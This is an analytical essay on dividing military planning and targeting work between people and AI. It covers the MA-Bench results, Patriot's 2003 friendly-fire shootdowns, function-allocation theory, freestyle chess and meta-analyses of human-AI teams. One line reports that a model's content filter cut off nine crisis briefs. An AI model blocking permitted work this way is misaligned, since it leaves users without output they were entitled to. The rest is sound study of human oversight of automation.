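Scale AI's researchers have also published MA-Bench, a far more thorough test of the same step, and its results are much less flattering than the company's advertising. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that included unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements covering what a good analysis should include and what mistakes it should avoid. Twenty language models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another model marked them.

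The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58 per cent for points stated in a single document, 49 per cent for points that required combining facts, and 33 per cent for judgements that no document stated and the models had to infer. Every model showed this pattern. Pass rates also varied between parts of the analysis.

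| Part of the analysis | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| What the force must do and must not do | 72% |
| The higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Forces and resources | 41% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander needs before deciding | 31% |

The models were good at carrying forward what the documents stated but poor at anticipating the decisions the commander would have to make. In one crisis scenario, the United States intervenes to protect civilians in Cuba. Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of the killings in another, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, although it had the facts to do so.

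About 60 per cent of the failures to meet a requirement were outright omissions like this one, and fewer than 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements. This makes mission analysis harder to check than the weapon plans in the second DASH trial. An officer who knows infrared sensors can spot the wrong weapon in a plan, but has to do much of the analysis independently to notice a missing inference, which uses up the time the software was supposed to save.

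On average, the models also made between three and five mistakes per brief that the experts had specifically warned against. A typical mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs across two of the ten crises, a problem that a headquarters would need to discover before a war.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask people to write briefs for comparison, because each would take a planning team a week or more. A human staff would not necessarily get everything right, and a tired one with a day to work might leave out as much as the models did, or far less. When four qualified planners marked the same 190 items, they split evenly on 26, so even experts disagree about whether a brief has made a point.

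The scores may understate what machines can do. Each model received everything in one prompt, whereas purpose-built systems can break up the work and have one agent check another, an approach that has helped in forecasting. Cutting the briefs to 3,000 words lowered some models' scores, and stronger models have come out since. But making the models reason for longer changed their scores by at most 8 points out of 100, and not always upwards, so extra computing time alone is unlikely to supply the missing judgements.

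### Planning against an enemy who responds

The DASH scores rate plans as drafts, before they are tested against an enemy. An older study, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), illustrates why this matters. Language models wrote courses of action for a simulated battle and revised them after human feedback. The best version scored only 3.4 per cent below a human expert on average, but the overall score obscured a difference in losses that would matter a great deal to a commander. The expert destroyed more of the enemy, and the models' plans led to more friendly casualties even after feedback.

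The expert could also keep giving commands throughout the battle, so some of the human advantage may have come from reacting well rather than from a better initial plan. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the size of the gap is out of date. Comparing finished plans still does not measure how well humans or machines respond when a plan goes wrong.

The "Mindgame" tournament at Marine Corps University should provide newer evidence. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, government civilians and contractors could apply to play online wargames involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups against an AI adversary. The company Strategy Robot used game theory to build the AI, which revises its courses of action as the opponent moves instead of following a script. Play is scheduled from 1 December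 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no final results yet.

The human players will be able to discuss their past games with a language model to look for ways to improve. If they start winning in the later rounds, that would suggest people can learn the patterns in an AI's play and exploit them, as an enemy would try to. If they keep losing, the claim that humans are better at adapting will look much weaker. Either way, the result will come from a game whose software fixes what every ship and missile can do. Richards and Arrington point out that a real headquarters also has to work with damaged networks and incomplete information, and a campaign gives both sides days or weeks to invent something the game's designers left out.

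### When the mission stops making sense

All these tests give the planner an objective. The DASH teams received a commander's intent, the models in MA-Bench received an order from above, and a wargame has to define what counts as winning. Nobody has yet compared people and machines at deciding what a force should try to achieve. Such a comparison would be hard to score because choosing an objective largely means weighing outcomes.

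A related ability, recognising when an order no longer serves its purpose, should be easier to test. Suppose that on the second day the civilians in the town hear a rumour of mines on the road to the bridge and leave by another route. The brigade can still hold the bridge as ordered, and software like the winner of the third DASH trial could offer dozens of ways to do so, nearly all of them viable. But soldiers might die defending a crossing that nobody was using. Someone has to realise from a report about refugees that the reason for the order has gone, and then ask the higher headquarters whether the brigade should still be there.

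An exercise could include, among hundreds of other reports, one showing that the mission no longer made sense, and record how long each staff or system took to question the mission. It would also need runs in which the mission still made sense, because otherwise a useless system that questioned its orders every hour would do well on the test.

MA-Bench offers an indirect hint of how today's models would do. Staffs prepare for moments like this by listing what the commander needs to know and the points at which a new decision may be necessary, and the models scored worst on these two parts of the analysis. For the brigade, one item should be whether civilians are still using the bridge. A model that failed to list that question in advance might still notice the answer when it arrived. Software that reads every report might also notice it sooner than a staff that has slept for four hours and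 spent two days planning the defence of the bridge.

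## Whether the work can be split into separate functions

The officers defending the bridge know which reports matter partly because they analysed the mission themselves. If software had done the analysis and drafted the plan, they might read the report about refugees without remembering why they were holding the bridge. The separation premise is that designers can assign functions one by one without changing them, which would rule out this kind of loss.

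Dividing work between people and machines can lower performance if doing one function helps people do the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a crew has to track an aircraft and then judge whether it is hostile, and succeeds only if it gets both right. People do each correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the machine tracks correctly 98 per cent of the time and judges correctly 80 per cent. Assigning each function to the better performer should give a success rate of 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88 per cent, against 81 per cent for people doing both. But if people who no longer track aircraft judge them correctly only 80 per cent of the time, the divided team succeeds in 78 per cent of cases, which is worse than people alone and no better than the machine alone.

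So the premise doesn't have to be exactly true. In this example, the division is still worthwhile as long as people's judging stays above about 83 per cent. A designer needs to know how much worse people judge when a machine takes over the neighbouring work, and whether anything can prevent this.

### Objections to dividing the work

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan tried to explain why, after a decade of effort, human factors still had no adequate method for allocating functions. He blamed the habit of comparing people with machines. In his view the two complement each other, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. A radar measures an aircraft's speed as accurately at three in the morning as at noon, while the operator beside it may know that a squadron is due home. Ranking the two at "identifying aircraft" would miss that each supplies information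 the other lacks.

Jordan's contrast is itself a comparison, though, and his claim that machines have no flexibility is out of date. A language model that can draft orders and then discuss them has some. Saying that people and machines complement each other also does not settle who should do what.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a more detailed account of what goes wrong, drawing on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who distrusts operators automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection and often include the hardest.

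Doing the easy work also helps operators do the hard work. Operators who run a plant by hand keep a mental picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Some came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up this picture. Somebody who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to do so. They are also out of practice, and they take over just when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the monitors of her day were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

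Bainbridge's most damaging point for the UK division is that when a computer makes a decision because it decides better than a person, the person cannot confirm in real time that the decision is right. The person can only judge whether it looks acceptable, and if they disagree, nobody has a good reason to prefer their answer. Bainbridge called checking the computer in this way an "impossible task". Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies she had described remained.

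Hoffman and colleagues replaced the comparison of abilities with a list of what each side needs from the other.

| Machines need people to | People need machines to |
|---|---|
| Keep them suited to the context | Keep them informed of events as they happen |
| Steady them when the world changes | Correct and extend what they perceive |
| Repair the categories they work with | Help them act on a changing situation |
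| Keep their model of the world in line with reality | Put their own models of the world into working form |

On this account, a machine detects only the changes that its categories allow for. A program with categories only for aircraft and missiles may classify a flock of birds as one or the other until somebody adds a category for birds. People cannot finish updating the categories before an operation starts, so they cannot do their share and then leave the machine to do its own. Hoffman and colleagues give up the idea of separate functions, but they still rely on comparing people with machines, and describe people as highly sensitive to context and highly adaptable, without comparable limits.

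Dekker and Woods (2002) object that automation transforms the work people still do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A designer therefore cannot replace a person with a machine and expect everything else to stay the same. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, recall a study of new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The equipment took over some of the monitoring but also created work that nobody had allocated. To get a usable display, technicians had to plug in the cables, label each channel, set the sensors to zero and choose which channels to show, then repeat these steps before the next operation.

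### What defenders of allocation can reply

Defenders of the Fitts list answer that Fitts and his colleagues foresaw much of this, and de Winter and Dodou find it ironic that later writers presented idle human monitors and fading skills as ironies they had discovered themselves. That foresight answers the charge of naivety, but it does not support the premise that the work can be split into separate functions.

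Defenders of function allocation have a stronger argument when they say that somebody still has to decide who does what. A missile either launches without an operator's consent or waits for it, and a designer who declines to choose leaves the choice to whoever writes the software. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of complementarity do not tell designers whether to automate a particular function, and are very hard to test. They cite Lintern's reply to Dekker and his co-authors that nobody who abandons function allocation can engage seriously with engineers. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, also considers role allocation critical to a system's design, but admits that sixty years of work had brought little progress.

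Some of the critics would accept this. Bainbridge wrote only that assigning each task to whoever is best at it was "no longer sufficient". Rayo (2026), in *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?*, wants his colleagues to drop the phrase but accepts that any design includes an allocation. He argues that a design must also cover how people and machines move from one arrangement to another.

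One experiment also gives some support for a simple division. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, had 26 people remove simulated damage from a surface with a tool on a robot arm. They spoiled less of the undamaged surface when the person guided the tool and the robot pressed down than when the roles were reversed, which is consistent with the Fitts list. But each person made only five attempts under each arrangement, far too few for any skill to fade. Guiding and pressing worked as separate jobs because the designers had linked them, so that the robot stopped pressing when the person lifted the tool a few millimetres.

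### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is an American missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects objects, and its software classifies them as, for example, aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. American Patriot units made eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

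John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the US Army Research Laboratory's assessment of the two incidents. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes a division of labour much like the one in the UK documents. The software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, so those fell to the operators, if they had the time and expertise.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that Patriot's designers paid little attention to which functions were left to operators, whether operators could reasonably perform them, or how to train people for them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but the US Army assumed that crews would make up for this and never tested the assumption.

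After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army also reduced its crews' experience and training. The remaining training was mostly drills in fixed routines, even though the software was taking over more of the routine work. An Army board of inquiry later criticised this training for neglecting high-level judgement.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, as the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The battery sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force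 Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's own inquiry, shows that the crew had little information on which to base their decision.

| To judge the object, the crew needed | What they had |
|---|---|
| A reliable classification | Software criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and therefore a descending Tornado |
| A working identification check | No reply from the Tornado, whose transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew, and no codes for a second kind of check |
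| A picture of the surrounding air traffic | A radio relay through a neighbouring battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from America |
| Practice at spotting false alarms | Training in recognising generic threats |
| Time | About a minute according to the Ministry, or less than ten seconds according to Hawley |

The Ministry adds that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

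Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Some days later, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that the units prepare. Because Patriot was still in automatic mode, it fired once a launcher was available. Hawley believes that the missile's seeker then looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a nearby F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

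In both cases people formally had the final decision, but by the time they could make it, the software had already done most of the recognition and presented the result as a named symbol. To disagree, the crew facing the Tornado would have had to reconstruct a picture of the air traffic very quickly. People who had been classifying the traffic themselves all night would already have had that picture. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system".

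He also observes that training in rote drills makes people brittle in the same way as the software, so that they cope with the situations they have rehearsed and fail in others. This weakens the human side of Hoffman and colleagues' list, because people can be sensitive to context but an organisation can fail to develop that sensitivity in them.

The division of labour does not explain everything that went wrong. The dead transponder and missing radio equipment would have misled even a crew that classified every object by hand. Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode since 1992, so the incidents confirmed what he already believed. But the RAF inquiry, which had no stake in his theory, also blamed crew training and the doctrine of firing early. Similar mistakes occurred when the Army tested new software and command arrangements it had designed to prevent them, again with an undertrained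 unit.

The nine successful interceptions also matter. A ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complicated for people to control in detail, so the Army could not have solved the problem by giving all the work back to its crews. It needed another way to organise the decision on whether to fire at an unidentified object descending towards a battery.

### Levels and stages of automation

One way to divide the work is to automate it by degrees. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the operator does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it ignores the operator altogether. Patriot's two modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6.

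In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers choose a level separately for each of four stages of the work.

| Stage | For the descending object | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Follow the object and check for a friendly reply | Machine | Machine |
| Analysing it | Work out what the object is | Machine, with any context people can add | Machine, with any context people can add |
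| Deciding | Fire or hold fire | Machine suggests, person approves | Machine, unless a person objects |
| Acting | Launch the missile and guide it | Machine | Machine |

The two modes differ only in how they handle the decision, but the mistakes of 2003 began in the analysis. Requiring a person's approval for every shot would not have changed the symbol on the screen. For slow, doubtful cases, a designer could instead automate less of the analysis. The crew would see the object's height, speed and course, the missing reply and two or three possible explanations, and would classify it themselves, though they would not have time to do this against ballistic missiles.

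The scheme only sets out the options, so it does not assume that people are better at judgement. But a designer who heavily automates the first two stages and leaves the decision to people needs a reason. If the reason is that people are more skilled at making the decision, the design again relies on the comparison premise.

Splitting the work into separate functions is becoming harder. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that generative AI automates all four stages of the work at once. A language model that reads the radar reports, explains what the object is and drafts the order to fire leaves no natural gap between analysis and decision where a person could step in. Pak and colleagues add that the classic findings on how automation affects people come from trained operators in narrow fields, and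 nobody yet knows whether they hold for generative AI.

### Changing the allocation during the task

Sheridan also distinguished between sharing control, in which a person and a computer handle different aspects of a task at the same time, and trading it, in which one hands over to the other. Switching Patriot to automatic mode is an example of trading control, as is the UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 idea that operators raise and lower the level of automation as they work.

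On quiet nights, crews at the battery might classify objects themselves, and the software would alert them only when its classification differed from theirs. They would switch to automatic mode when many ballistic missiles arrived at once. Hawley accepts that a mass attack requires a high level of automation, and that operators who trusted it too little could interfere with it. Classifying objects on quiet nights would keep the crews in practice. Bainbridge suggested something similar for industrial plants, that operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift.

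It would make sense for people to decide on quiet nights and the machine on busy ones, even if people were the worse judges. Quiet nights would give people practice when a slow answer does little harm, and the machine would take the busy nights because people can attend to only so much. People would still have to be competent, since they would sometimes decide without help.

The F/A-18 incident shows a danger in varying the automation during an operation. Putting the launchers on standby did this, and it changed the meaning of an ordinary order. An officer who told the launchers to get ready was, without realising it, telling the system to fire. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement, so commanders who wanted something in between had to improvise. Designers could build in an intermediate mode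 and test it beforehand. But every extra mode is something else for the crew to remember under pressure, so modes should be few and impossible to mistake for one another.

### Working out who needs help from whom

Interdependence analysis, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for teams of people and robots, starts from how each side can help the other. The analyst lists the abilities that a task requires and records, for each one, whether the person and the machine can provide it alone, provide it unreliably, contribute only with help, or not contribute at all. The analyst also records where one could usefully help the other, and each such case leads to a design requirement. To give and receive this help, each partner needs to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary.

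The battery needs to be able to tell a returning aircraft from an anti-radiation missile. The software can do this alone, but unreliably. The crew could help if they knew which flights were due home. To do so, they would need the display to show which criteria the object met and how narrowly. They would also need to know that the software may change its classification if the object turns, and have a way to make the system hold fire on that one object until it comes within a set distance.

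Software could also help the crew, by listing the friendly flights expected on the object's course and warning that nobody had loaded the codes for one of the identification checks. If somebody had done this analysis for the battery that shot down the Tornado, it would probably have revealed the missing codes and radio equipment before the crew needed them.

The method can still work if people no longer have better judgement than machines, because people can give useful help with a task that they do worse overall. A crew might classify fewer objects correctly than the software but know about a returning flight that the software does not. If the machine had all of the crew's information and used it better, the analyst would find little for the crew to contribute to the classification. The analyst's entries are only opinions until somebody tests them in a trial. Even a correct entry is no use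 if the crew cannot help in time, for example if the help takes thirty seconds and they have only ten.

### Referring cases one at a time

A designer can also keep the function whole and divide the cases between the machine and a person. The machine handles each object unless a person is more likely to be right about it. Machine-learning researchers call this learning to defer.

Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the machine classifies object *x* correctly, and *h*(*x*) the probability that the crew would. *L* is the loss from a mistake, and *d*(*x*) is the expected loss from the delay while the crew think. Leaving the object to the machine then has an expected cost of (1 − *m*(*x*)) × *L*. Referring it to the crew has an expected cost of (1 − *h*(*x*)) × *L* + *d*(*x*). The system should therefore refer the object when

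*h*(*x*) − *m*(*x*) > *d*(*x*) / *L*

Suppose that the machine has a 70 per cent chance of being right about an object, the crew have an 85 per cent chance, and a mistake does 100 units of harm. Referring the object to the crew then reduces the expected harm from a mistake by 15 units. If the object is a minute away and the delay does 5 units of harm, the system should refer it. If the object is seconds away and the delay does 40, the machine should decide. Either choice could be right for the Tornado, depending on whether the crew had the Ministry's minute or Hawley's ten seconds.

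If delay carried no penalty, the system would choose whichever of the human or the machine was more likely to be right. This is the literal reading of the Fitts list, applied to one object at a time. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through do different amounts of harm, so a real system would have to compare the expected losses from each.

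Under this rule, people could be worse at judgement than the machine on average and still receive the few kinds of object they understand better. If there were no such objects, the system would refer nothing to them, and any reason for involving them in the decision would have to be something other than their skill at it.

Estimating *m*(*x*) is hardest when the machine is wrong but reports high certainty. The Tornado met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so software that reported its certainty might well have given a high figure. A designer would need records of how often the software misidentified similar objects, and a war with eleven engagements provides very few. Exercises could provide more if friendly aircraft flew towards the batteries with their transponders off, on the routes pilots actually use to return.

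The crew's accuracy, *h*(*x*), is also hard to determine because it depends on how often the system refers objects to them. A crew that receives one object in fifty gets little practice, and sees each one without having followed the traffic around it. Suppose their accuracy on the object a minute away falls from 85 to 74 per cent. They are then only 4 points more accurate than the machine, which is less than the 5-point penalty for the delay, so the system stops referring such objects and the crew lose what practice they had.

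To prevent this, the designer could send the crew extra objects to classify for practice, while the machine's answer still controls the launchers. The crew must not be able to tell which objects are practice, or they may stop taking the practice ones seriously.

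## Whether a person improves on a better machine

Practice objects may keep a crew competent, but they don't show that the machine does better with the crew than alone, which the combination premise requires. The UK Ministry of Defence's main evidence for that premise was the 2005 chess tournament.

### Chess teams since 2005

In May and June 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could consult any computer during their games. About fifty teams entered the qualifying round, and grandmasters and prominent computer teams joined for the main event. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals despite far superior hardware. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. The only machine to reach the quarter-finals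 without human help then lost badly to a grandmaster using a weaker machine.

The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1,685 and 1,381, while one grandmaster in the quarter-finals was rated 2,542. They used three ordinary computers, one of them borrowed from Cramton's father. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they describe how they narrowed each position to about three candidate moves, split the analysis between them and compared different programs' evaluations of anything promising. They had studied how each program evaluated certain kinds of position, and they prepared openings for particular opponents. At one point in a game they won in the final, nearly every program recommended a pawn move, but they moved their queen because this would force their opponent to misplace his own.

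The tournament is good evidence that people could improve on the chess programs of 2005. But it fits the allocation argument badly, because Cramton and Stephen were much worse at judging chess positions than the grandmasters they beat. They attributed their success largely to preparation and knowing their programs well. Most of their opponents also used computers, so their victory mainly shows that one team used its machines better than the others. The evidence that teams beat machines comes from the results of the few machines that entered alone.

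Playchess hosted eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and a team of human and machine consistently came first, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025). In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan compared the moves from about 850 team performances, and from as many by computers playing alone in the same years, with the choices of a stronger program from 2013. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched the later program most often, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes.

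By 2014, teams of people and chess programs had only a small lead over programs playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a thirty-player tournament that Nickel directed. After 18 of the 29 rounds, the teams led the unaided programs by 53.5 points to 42.5, a margin that could be due to chance over 96 games. Twenty of the teams' 24 wins came with the white pieces, which move first. Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one. One private program, running on powerful hardware, broke even against the teams.

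In a larger event in 2017, the difference had nearly disappeared. In the running commentary *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, the competitor Ozymandias estimated ratings after twenty rounds. Among regular entrants, two that the organisers listed as programs playing alone were rated a few points above three teams. At an earlier stage, 89 per cent of games had been drawn. The economist Tyler Cowen had written a book that used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), he advised keeping people away from AlphaZero, though he thought they might still arbitrate when several such programs disagreed.

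Correspondence chess gives people their best chance to improve on a computer's play, because players may use computers and can think about a move for days. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) describes a world championship that lasted more than two years. Jon Edwards took the title with two wins, one from an opponent's clerical error and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding such cases, 120 games produced one ordinary win. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another game but drew it.

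Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that he could still out-research the machines a few years earlier. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a move that people and programs had overlooked because it seems at first to lose a piece. Neural-network programs have since closed nearly all such gaps. The first 55 games to finish in the next world final were all draws. A forum thread (Jouni, 2023, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*) records that the first nine wins came after one of the players had died.

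Chess may exaggerate how little people can add. Two nearly perfect players will usually draw, even if a person is helping one of them, whereas military planning is nowhere near perfect. Chess players also see the whole board, unlike military planners. In the comments on avturchin's *gwern about centaurs*, a reader objects that such games say little about other human work. The writer Gwern replies that people who drew general lessons from chess when it favoured teams can't complain when others do the same now. By the same reasoning, if the Ministry treats a 2005 tournament as evidence about military headquarters, it should also count the correspondence championships that followed.

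### The arithmetic of review

In many proposed systems, the machine gives an answer and a person can overrule it. Such a reviewer helps by correcting wrong answers and does harm by spoiling right ones. If the machine is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, the share of right answers after review is

*p* + *c*(1 − *p*) − *sp*

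Suppose an officer reviews 400 plans, corrects 40 per cent of the bad ones and spoils 5 per cent of the good ones.

| | Machine right 70% of the time | Machine right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans before review | 280 | 380 |
| Bad plans corrected | 48 | 8 |
| Good plans spoiled | 14 | 19 |
| Good plans after review | 314 (78.5%) | 369 (92.25%) |

The same officer, working equally well, improves the weaker machine's results and worsens the stronger one's, because the stronger machine leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more good plans to spoil. The officer breaks even when *p* equals *c*/(*c* + *s*), which here is about 89 per cent. An adjustment to the algorithm from the second DASH trial raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. This officer would have clearly improved the algorithm's results before the adjustment and slightly worsened them afterwards.

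The officer's own accuracy at planning doesn't appear in the formula, so an officer who plans worse than the machine can still improve its output by correcting some bad plans and rarely spoiling good ones. But this becomes much harder as the machine improves. An officer who corrects 40 per cent of bad plans has to spoil fewer than about 2 per cent of good ones to help a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time, and fewer than 0.4 per cent if it is right 99 per cent of the time. The officer may also correct a smaller share of the bad plans, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot and the officer sees fewer of them.

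This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and they often aren't. If a bad plan leaves an aircraft without enough fuel to get home, while spoiling a good one wastes ten minutes of staff time, correcting eight bad plans may be well worth spoiling nineteen good ones. Review is therefore most valuable where wrongly sending a plan back does little harm. This isn't the case for a Patriot crew under attack, who may let a missile through if they wrongly overrule the system.

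### Experiments on teams from 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together did the same task, such as classifying images or detecting fake reviews. This gave 370 comparisons between a team and whichever of its members did better alone.

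They measured the difference with Hedges' *g*, which expresses it in standard deviations. A positive figure means that the team beat its better member.

| Comparisons | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People did better alone than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI did better alone than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

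The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall figure runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so the average loss was probably real but could have been slight. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and may be due to chance. Teams beat people working alone by 0.64. That is the relevant figure for an organisation that must keep a person in the job, but it doesn't support the premise that the team beats the machine.

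One study in the collection shows how much the accuracy of a human-AI team depends on which of the two is better at the task. It used the same kind of participants, the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. When identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time but people only 55 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent, less than the AI alone.

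The review formula implies that people corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes about birds to raise accuracy from 73 per cent to 90, and more if they spoiled any of its right answers. With the hotel reviews, if they corrected 40 per cent of its mistakes, they must also have spoiled about 20 per cent of its right answers. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, people lose the ability to help a machine as it overtakes them, unless they can learn its weaknesses another way.

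These experiments are a weaker test of the UK division of labour than they may appear. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is closer to what the Ministry describes. Their average effect was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. The review arrangement is still relevant to defence because a planned division of labour easily turns into review, as it did with Patriot in semi-automatic mode. The AI systems also dated from 2023 or earlier, and results varied greatly between experiments.

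The participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about thirty cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people were told. Teams in those conditions did slightly better on average than their better member (+0.12), and teams in the other conditions did worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

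The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Teams averaged +0.30 when they received explanations and learned the right answers, and −0.31 when they received explanations alone. An explanation may help people only if they can find out when it is wrong. But no study varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback.

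A trained crew has far more practice than someone who has classified thirty photographs, so the average loss in the meta-analysis may not apply to them. But crews learn most when they are told the right answer soon after each decision, which is rarely possible in war. An exercise can provide this feedback if the organisers go through the cases with the crew afterwards and show which of their corrections to the machine were mistakes.

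### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the usual explanation for poor human review. It can't by itself make a team worse than its machine, because if an officer accepts every output, the team is exactly as accurate as the machine. The teams judging hotel reviews did worse than their AI because people overruled it when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues report that relying on AI too much and relying on it too little are both common.

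Automation bias is harmful when an organisation relies on human review, as the US Army did with its Patriot crews. With the machine that is right 70 per cent of the time, an officer who accepts every plan misses the 8.5 points that careful review would have gained, and the commander may still believe that someone has checked the plans.

Working with a machine can also make skilled people worse than they would be alone. Nickel describes a game in the 2014 tournament in which a player traded queens and settled for a draw because several programs rated a winning attack as no better. His opponent, watching another program, noticed the attack's strength during the three and a half minutes the player spent on his move. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite a similar result from a creative writing experiment. Experts did worse when a language model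 did most of the writing, because its text anchored their own ideas. Non-experts improved when they wrote the text themselves and used the model for comments.

Language models may make the problem harder to notice. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, describes a "fluency trap" in which people trust a system more without making better decisions. A staff officer who spots weak analysis by its clumsy writing would lose that clue with a model that writes every brief equally well. The MA-Bench results suggest that the officer would mostly be looking for missing points, which are harder to notice in good prose than false statements are.

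More recent comparisons of human-AI teams with AI alone have had mixed results. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a study in which doctors used ChatGPT to help with diagnosis. When ChatGPT made the first diagnosis and the doctors gave a second opinion, they did better together than either did alone, but when the order was reversed, they did worse than ChatGPT alone. If the doctors who went second had shown strong automation bias, they would have done no better than ChatGPT, so they evidently corrected more of its diagnoses than they spoiled. Kahn doesn't give the size of the differences, which a hospital would need to know before arranging its work around them.

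Kahn also describes a study of advertisements for beauty products in which AI working alone did best. Its adverts raised the click-through rate by 19 per cent in an online trial. Adverts that experts created and AI then edited were less effective than the experts' unedited work, so review by a machine can make good work worse. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people and AI appraised medical evidence. Together they assessed systematic reviews, which pool the findings of many studies, with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, better than either could alone.

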